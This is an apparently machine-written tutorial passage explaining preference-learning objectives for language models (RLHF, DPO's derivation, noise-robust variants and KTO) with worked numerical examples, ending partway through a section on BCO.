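# How preference-learning objectives differ in feedback, length, margin and policy drift

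## Turning preference judgements into a training loss

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model according to judgements of its answers. Raters, either people or other models, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like it more likely. This stage normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Comparisons suit questions with many acceptable answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that a rater who could not write an ideal answer can often still pick the safer or more useful of two.

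Before 2023, the usual way to learn from such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with one loss applied directly to the language model's own probabilities. This method, DPO, has many descendants, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. All of these are preference objectives, which are losses that train a model on judgements of responses without a separate reward model. They differ in the form of feedback they assume, how they treat long answers, how large a gap they aim for between good and bad answers, and how far they let the model move from its starting point.

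Developers still train models with DPO or closely related methods. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists recent examples, including Olmo 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 (both November 2025) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025). Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods that can produce better models.

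### The probability of a whole answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ is the product of these token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

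Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. If a two-token response has token probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.69 and −2.30. Their sum is −3.00, which is the logarithm of the response's probability, 0.05. No token can raise the total, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. A long response therefore tends to have a very low log-probability even when each of its tokens is quite likely.

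The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is the response, and the policy is the language model being trained. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the policy as a distribution over sequences of tokens that starts as a copy of the original model and changes during training. SFT is the simplest way to change it, by minimising $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ on example responses. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how much the policy changes.

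The standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages the quantity in the brackets, which is the log-probability of the response under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. This difference, the log-ratio, appears in most of the losses that follow. The average is over the policy's own responses rather than a fixed set of texts, which matters for how well a loss on fixed data can control policy drift, the movement of the policy away from the reference model.

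### From comparisons to a reward

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts are for "win" and "lose"). Such a label gives the direction of the preference and nothing about its size. To get from labels to numbers, RLHF and DPO both rely on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, and which also serves to rate sports teams from their match results. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

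$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Because only differences in reward count, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, which makes DPO possible. The model also places all responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also cannot distinguish a close call from a careless judgement. Zhao points out that real labels also reflect tiredness, the instructions raters received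 and disagreement about values, but defends the model as convenient because it yields a simple likelihood.

RLHF uses this likelihood to fit the reward model. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset, which is logistic regression on reward differences. The second stage then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

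The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. A policy trained to maximise the score alone could settle on a few odd responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety in the policy's output.

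This problem is hard to solve directly because text generation picks discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the expected reward through the sampled text. They instead use reinforcement learning algorithms, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which sample fresh responses throughout training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this approach requires four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

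### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the same penalised objective and never runs the reinforcement learning. It has four steps.

The first step finds the best policy in closed form. For a fixed prompt, write the KL divergence out as an average and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]
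=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(x,y)}\right],\qquad u(x,y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $u$. The obstacle is that $u$ does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum repairs this. Call the sum $Z(x)$, the normaliser:

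$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad
\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model reweighted so that responses with high reward become more likely.

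The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward moves the optimal policy from the reference. Suppose only two responses exist, A and B, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 1. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.216 at $\beta=10$, 0.405 at $\beta=1$ and 0.9998 at $\beta=0.1$.

The second step turns the formula around. Let $h^*(x,y)$ be the log-ratio of a response under the optimal policy: its log-probability under $\pi^*$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

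$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of its optimal policy. On its own, this has little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ responses that are ten tokens long.

In the third step that sum disappears. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both:

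$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,h^*(x,y_w)-\beta\,h^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the toy case at $\beta=1$, the log-ratio is 0.705 for B and −0.295 for A. Each is below the true reward by $\log Z=0.295$, so this term cancels when we subtract them, leaving exactly 1, the true difference in reward. The cancellation requires a pair of responses, so losses for unpaired feedback need another way to deal with $Z(x)$.

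Finally, put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, where the unknown optimum stood, and choose $\theta$ to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the trainable policy to the reference policy, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss is the same as the reward model's, with $\beta h_\theta$ in place of the reward. Training needs the log-probabilities of two given responses under both policies and generates no text.

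Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality if the reference model gives every response some probability. Among reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one then has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) makes this condition explicit by stating the identity between reward and optimal policy for a "tabular" policy, one with a separate adjustable number for every pair of prompt and response. A neural network shares its weights across all prompts, so it may be unable to represent the ideal $\pi^*$, in which case the equivalence with RLHF holds only approximately.

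### What the loss does to a policy

The gradient shows how a single pair changes the model. Write "gap" for the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out of the derivative, and for one pair

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot\text{gap})\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

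The bracket contains the direction of the update: up for the preferred response, down for the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\cdot\text{gap})$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the policy has the pair badly the wrong way round, one half when the gap is zero, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. (The appendix of the DPO paper prints the two terms inside this sigmoid in the wrong order. The main text has them right, and Lambert's line-by-line derivation agrees with it.)

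The weight seems to matter in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated a single word dozens of times. Training can keep lowering a response's probability indefinitely, and the weight limits this without stopping it completely.

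The DPO paper also tests whether DPO optimises the penalised objective it is derived from. GPT-2-large, a small model by present standards, continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced the human rater so that the true reward was known. For each of 25,000 review openings, the model wrote four continuations, and all six pairs among them became training data. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, the researchers recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. This is good evidence that the DPO loss optimises the penalised objective when the data are clean. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because the classifier always favoured the continuation it scored higher, without the random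 errors that raters make under the Bradley–Terry model.

### A two-answer example

Numbers make it easier to compare one loss with another. Take a prompt with a preferred answer of 40 tokens and a rejected answer of 10 tokens, partway through training:

| | Tokens | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 40 | −60 | −56 | +4 |
| Rejected answer | 10 | −12 | −14 | −2 |

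The policy has moved in the right direction on both answers. It is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred answer ($e^4\approx 55$) and about a seventh as likely to produce the rejected one. The gap between the two log-ratios is $4-(-2)=6$. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, the sigmoid's input is 0.6 and its output is 0.646. If the policy were optimal for some reward, that reward would imply a 64.6% chance that a rater picks the preferred answer. The loss is $-\log 0.646$, or about 0.437.

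The policy still gives the rejected answer a far higher log-probability than the preferred one (−14 against −56), mostly because the rejected answer is short. The difference between the two log-probabilities was −48 under the reference model and is −42 under the policy, and the DPO loss depends only on this improvement of 6.

The next table keeps $\beta$ at 0.1 and lets the gap vary.

| Gap | Predicted preference | DPO loss | Weight in the gradient |
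|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.354 | 1.037 | 0.646 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 6 (the example) | 0.646 | 0.437 | 0.354 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 60 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With a larger $\beta$, the same movement has a greater effect on the loss. At $\beta=0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the example's gap of 6 gives a loss of 0.049 and a weight of 0.047, so this pair would have almost no further effect. Training on a pair would settle at the gap where the Bradley–Terry model matches how often raters chose each answer. If they chose the first answer 90% of the time, that gap would be 22 for $\beta=0.1$ and 4.4 for $\beta=0.5$. If they chose it every time, no finite gap would be enough.

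### The general template

DPO is one member of a family. In Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, the family has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\cdot\text{gap})\big],\qquad \text{gap}=s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)$$

where the score $s$ of a response is its log-ratio and $f$ is a convex function. Their starting point is that learning from comparisons is a classification problem. The sign of the gap is a guess about which response the rater picked, and $f$ is a smooth stand-in for counting wrong guesses. Statisticians have a stock of such functions, and several of them correspond to known objectives. The logistic function $\log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO, the hinge $\max(0,1-z)$ gives the core of an earlier method named SLiC, and the square $(z-1)^2$ gives IPO. The one requirement on $f$ is that it slopes downwards at zero, so that the first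 step away from the reference model widens the gap in the right direction. Beyond that point the functions part ways: the logistic keeps falling, the hinge goes flat, and the square rises again.

The same template covers most of the later objectives if $s$ can be something other than the log-ratio. Each of the four assumptions corresponds to a different part of the template.

| Assumption | Where it enters | DPO's version |
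|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Which responses the loss compares | One preferred and one rejected response to the same prompt |
| Length | How the score adds up over tokens | A plain sum, so every token counts in full |
| Margin | The shape of $f$, or a constant subtracted from the gap | No target: a wider gap always lowers the loss |
| Drift | The reference model inside the score, and $\beta$ | Log-ratio to a frozen reference, times $\beta$ |

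Tang and colleagues restrict the template to losses that contrast two responses, which leaves out objectives that act on each response's score separately. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a broader formula that adds such a term. One part takes the gap between length-normalised scores, subtracts a margin $m$ and applies a function $f$ to the result. The other part acts on the absolute scores and can help keep the responses' probabilities from drifting. Two coefficients weight the parts. The formula reduces to a length-normalised DPO when only the first part is active, $f$ is logistic and $m=0$.

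Designers can also change one assumption and leave the others alone. SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, adds a margin and drops the reference model. The length-normalised loss in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also divides by the number of tokens, but it applies this to log-ratios and keeps the reference model. Its margin depends on how strong the stated preference was.

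## How the type of feedback shapes the loss

A pairwise label doesn't show how strongly one response was preferred, whether either response was good, or how either would compare with an answer to a different prompt. DPO has the same limits because its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If both log-ratios in the two-answer example were 10 higher, the gap would still be 6 and the loss would still be 0.437.

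Developers often have feedback on single responses rather than comparisons between pairs. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, test suites return the share of tests that a program passes, and reward models produce scores. A loss that uses this feedback directly has to work on one response at a time, so the normaliser $Z(x)$ does not cancel as it does with pairs.

### Where paired labels mislead

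If both answers to a medical question are wrong, a careful rater picks the less dangerous one. DPO then raises that answer's probability relative to the other's, which can make a wrong answer more likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a milder case in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. If preferred responses tend to deserve 8 out of 10 and rejected ones 6, a model that usually writes answers worth 9 may get worse by imitating the preferred ones. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that models weaker than it had written about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Anyone who trains a newer model on an old public dataset is likely to have this problem.

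When both answers are good, the loss still pushes down the rejected one, even though the model would do well to produce it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, call these conflicting updates, because both responses could have improved the model. The damage depends on how the two answers differ. If they differ in length, tone and layout as well as in quality, the label doesn't identify which difference mattered. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant differences by having a stronger model revise each of the trained model's answers as lightly as possible. They used the original as the rejected response and the revision as the preferred one, and the resulting dataset gave the best results of the four they compared.

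The pairwise format doesn't allow ties, so a rater who sees no difference must pick at random, or the developers must drop the pair. If many raters labelled the same pair, their choices would split evenly and training would settle at a gap of zero. With only one label for the pair, DPO treats the random choice as a real preference and keeps widening the gap in favour of the chosen response.

Mislabelled pairs are worse, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their labels. Once the policy has learned to favour the better answer, its ranking contradicts the label on a mislabelled pair. With $\beta=0.1$, a mislabelled pair at a gap of −20 has a gradient weight of 0.881. A correctly labelled pair at a gap of +20 has a weight of 0.119, about a seventh as much.

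Preference labels for three answers to one prompt can form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The three gaps must sum to zero, so widening one narrows another. The total DPO loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero, where each pair contributes 0.693. The three answers then keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. This is a sensible compromise, but the policy would be the same if raters had seen no difference between the answers.

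### Modelling label noise

Labelling errors are common. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20–40%, with both human and model annotators. It also cites a study in which a 10% increase in the noise rate could cut DPO's win rate by 30%. *RE-PO* lists causes such as annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or adversarial labelling.

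The simplest model of noise supposes that someone has swapped each pair's labels with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ below one half. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two losses built on it. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ for the DPO loss with the labels as recorded and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with them reversed. Conservative DPO, also known as label-smoothed DPO, averages the two:

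$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$$

Robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction makes the loss correct on average. Let $a$ be the DPO loss under the true label and $b$ the loss under the false one. The recorded label is true with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the numerator is then $(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b$. It is false with probability $\varepsilon$, and the numerator is then $(1-\varepsilon)b-\varepsilon a$. In the probability-weighted average of the two numerators, the $b$ terms cancel, leaving $[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]\,a = (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $a$, the loss on clean data.

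The two corrections change the gradient in opposite directions. If DPO gives a pair the weight $w$, conservative DPO gives it $w-\varepsilon$ and robust DPO gives it $w+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and an assumed flip rate of 10%:

| | Loss in the example (gap 6) | Weight at gap 6 | Weight at gap 22 | Weight at gap 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
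| Conservative DPO | 0.497 | 0.254 | 0.000 | −0.098 |
| Robust DPO | 0.362 | 0.479 | 0.225 | 0.127 |

Conservative DPO treats every label as 90% certain. It widens the gap between the two responses to about 22, where the policy's implied preference is also 90%, and narrows any larger gap. Robust DPO gives every label more weight to make up for the false labels that cancel part of the signal. This weight never falls below 0.125, and the loss on a single pair falls without limit as the gap grows. Robust DPO therefore depends on errors cancelling across the dataset, and if a pair appears only once, with the wrong label, it pushes the policy strongly in the wrong direction.

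Noise also raises the amount of data needed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that, at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data. The factor is about 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. The result assumes that the policies' log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that the SFT model covers those features well.

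Their main test followed the film-review experiment in the DPO paper. They trained on 10,000 pairs after swapping each pair's labels with 40% probability. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean data. For a second test, they used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (Anthropic-HH) of comparisons between chatbot answers, and added no artificial noise in the reported runs. With Llama-2-7B and an assumed flip rate of 10%, the improvement in win rate over the SFT model was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for conservative DPO and 51.2% for robust DPO.

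In the film-review experiment, the researchers swapped the labels at random, so the result shows that the correction works when its assumption holds exactly. Real raters presumably make more mistakes on close pairs and on subjects they know little about. Developers also don't know the true flip rate, so they have to tune the value they use. Systematic bias is a different problem, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes distilling a reward model into the policy instead. It reports results similar to those of earlier direct methods on unbiased data and significantly better than those of DPO and IPO on biased data.

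### KTO: learning from good and bad examples

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a prompt, one response and a label of good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the account that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave of how people make choices under uncertainty. In this theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss from some reference point $z_0$. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the perceived value from experiments with monetary gambles:

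$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss matter a little less. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion. A gain of 100 dollars has a value of about 58, while a loss of 100 dollars has a value of about −129.

Ethayarajh and colleagues made several changes to turn this into a training loss. The outcome became the log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$, so a response "gains" when the policy makes it more likely than the reference model did. They replaced the power function with the sigmoid because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The sigmoid also flattens in both directions away from the reference point. In place of the single factor for losses, they put separate weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ on desirable and undesirable examples:

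$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies to the response, and including it only keeps the loss nonnegative. Training raises the log-ratio of good responses above the reference point and lowers that of bad responses below it. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner.

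The reference point is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. There is a reason for this choice beyond the psychology. DPO's derivation gave the reward of a response as $\beta h^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Averaging that expression over the optimal policy's responses gives the policy's mean reward, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence plus the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the mean from the reward removes the normaliser:

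$$r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]=\beta\,\big(h^*(x,y)-z_0\big)$$

At the optimum, the quantity inside KTO's sigmoid would be a response's reward relative to the policy's average reward for that prompt. This holds only with an exact KL divergence for each prompt, which KTO doesn't compute.

Sampling from the policy during training is slow, so KTO estimates the reference point from the responses already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the response that belongs to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the reference point is 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because the matched ones are often unusually good or bad, with extreme log-ratios. The estimate is biased, as they acknowledge, and all prompts in a batch share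 it, so the prompt-specific normaliser doesn't cancel exactly. Matrenok and colleagues describe KTO as dropping the normaliser.

No gradient flows through the reference point, which only sets where the sigmoid flattens. It still affects training over time, because if the policy raises all log-ratios indiscriminately, the reference point rises too and the loss on good examples doesn't fall. When SFT on the same good examples comes first, the estimate of the reference point quickly approaches zero, so developers can set it to zero and skip the computation.

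In the two-answer example, take $\beta=0.1$, a reference point of 1 and both weights equal to 1. The preferred answer counts as good and the rejected one as bad:

| | Log-ratio | Input to the sigmoid | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, labelled good | +4 | 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Rejected answer, labelled bad | −2 | 0.1 × (1 − (−2)) = 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.426 |

The two losses are equal because the reference point, 1, is halfway between the two log-ratios, −2 and 4. If both log-ratios rose by 10 and the reference point stayed at 1, the loss would fall to 0.214 on the preferred answer and rise to 0.668 on the rejected one, but DPO's loss would not change.

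KTO also treats apparent mistakes differently. The weight of an example in its gradient is $\lambda_y\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which peaks at the reference point and shrinks on both sides. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda_y=1$:

| Gap (DPO), or distance above the reference point for a good example (KTO) | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
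| 20 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In KTO, a response labelled good has little effect on training if the policy makes it far less likely than the reference model does. This protects training from mislabelled examples, but it also limits learning from correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise the risk of underfitting and suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

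Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO has a better worst case than DPO when labels contradict each other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model favoured B by 100 to 1, the trained policy would still favour B by about 1.7 to 1. KTO with equal weights raises the relative probability of A at every update. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DPO, because a 60% majority implies only a small difference in reward, and DPO balances that difference against the penalty on drift, as it was derived to do. KTO would keep raising A's relative probability even with a 51% majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

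### Setting the weights for unbalanced data

A product might collect ten complaints for every compliment, or the reverse. Without an adjustment, the more common label would dominate training. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

If there is one good example for every ten bad ones, the bad examples get a weight of $\lambda_U=1$ and the good examples get a weight $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. This range comes from trial and error. Giving the good examples 4/3 of the total weight of the bad ones worked best on a mixture of three datasets, while equal total weights worked best on UltraFeedback. The paper suggests that bad examples might carry more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding the worst responses matters most.

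The recommended range makes good examples count at least as much as bad ones, whereas people in the gambling experiments weighted losses more than twice as heavily as gains. The psychology is better read as inspiration for the loss function than as evidence for it. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge the quality of text differently from how they value monetary gambles.

### KTO's experiments and later tests

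The 2024 experiments trained seven models, from Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters to Llama with 30 billion, on Anthropic-HH and two other preference datasets. For KTO, the researchers split each pair into one good example and one bad example. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against the SFT target answers. With SFT first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without SFT produced much longer, rambling answers.

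The largest reported differences came from training Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. In the next table, GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate, as judged by a GPT-4 model.

| | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
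| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, log-sigmoid value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 5.3 lower on TydiQA. The last row shows KTO with the sigmoid replaced by its logarithm, the function in the DPO loss. This change removes the flattening for badly misplaced examples, and the scores drop to around DPO's level. Both versions used the same unpaired labels, so KTO's advantage here seems to come mostly from the shape of its loss.

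Two further experiments tested whether KTO needs both responses from each pair. In the first, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones, and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full pairs. In the second, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, and kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The win rate was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% for KTO on the full dataset and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so the lead over DPO is weak evidence that KTO is better, but the result shows that KTO can work without pairs.

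The gap between the KTO and DPO models was larger when humans judged them than when GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons per model, human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to the SFT target 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's answer to the target 62.1% of the time. This difference was significant, while the difference in GPT-4's judgments was not.

The researchers used DPO's default learning rate for every method, which may have reduced KTO's performance, since they found that KTO's best learning rate was usually two to ten times higher. Tuning each method separately could therefore change the results.

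Later results are less favourable to KTO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO improved win rate on Anthropic-HH only about half as much as DPO did. Matrenok and colleagues left KTO out of their comparisons, partly because earlier work on similar benchmarks had placed it below both DPO and SimPO. Developers still choose KTO where its data format fits. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, uses a KTO-style loss and describes its separate handling of good and bad labels as robust to imbalance.

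Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary feedback, especially when one label is much more common than the other. They expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions. The later results are consistent with that advice, but they make it hard to defend the general claim that KTO matches or exceeds DPO.

### Unpaired data and pointwise losses

The KTO experiments mix up the type of feedback with the type of loss. Raters can either compare two responses to the same prompt or label single responses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, call a loss pairwise if it depends on the difference between two scores, and pointwise if it pushes each score up or down independently. A pointwise loss can be used on paired comparisons, as KTO was in most of its own experiments.

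| | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired data | DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO | NCA, APO-zero, KTO on split pairs |
| Unpaired data | Requires building pairs first | KTO, BCO |

Paired data can be used with more than one loss, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of score. In the losses below, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses.

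Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), from Jung and colleagues, treats the policy as a classifier that should recognise good and bad responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-\delta)-\log\sigma\big(-(s_l-\delta)\big)$$

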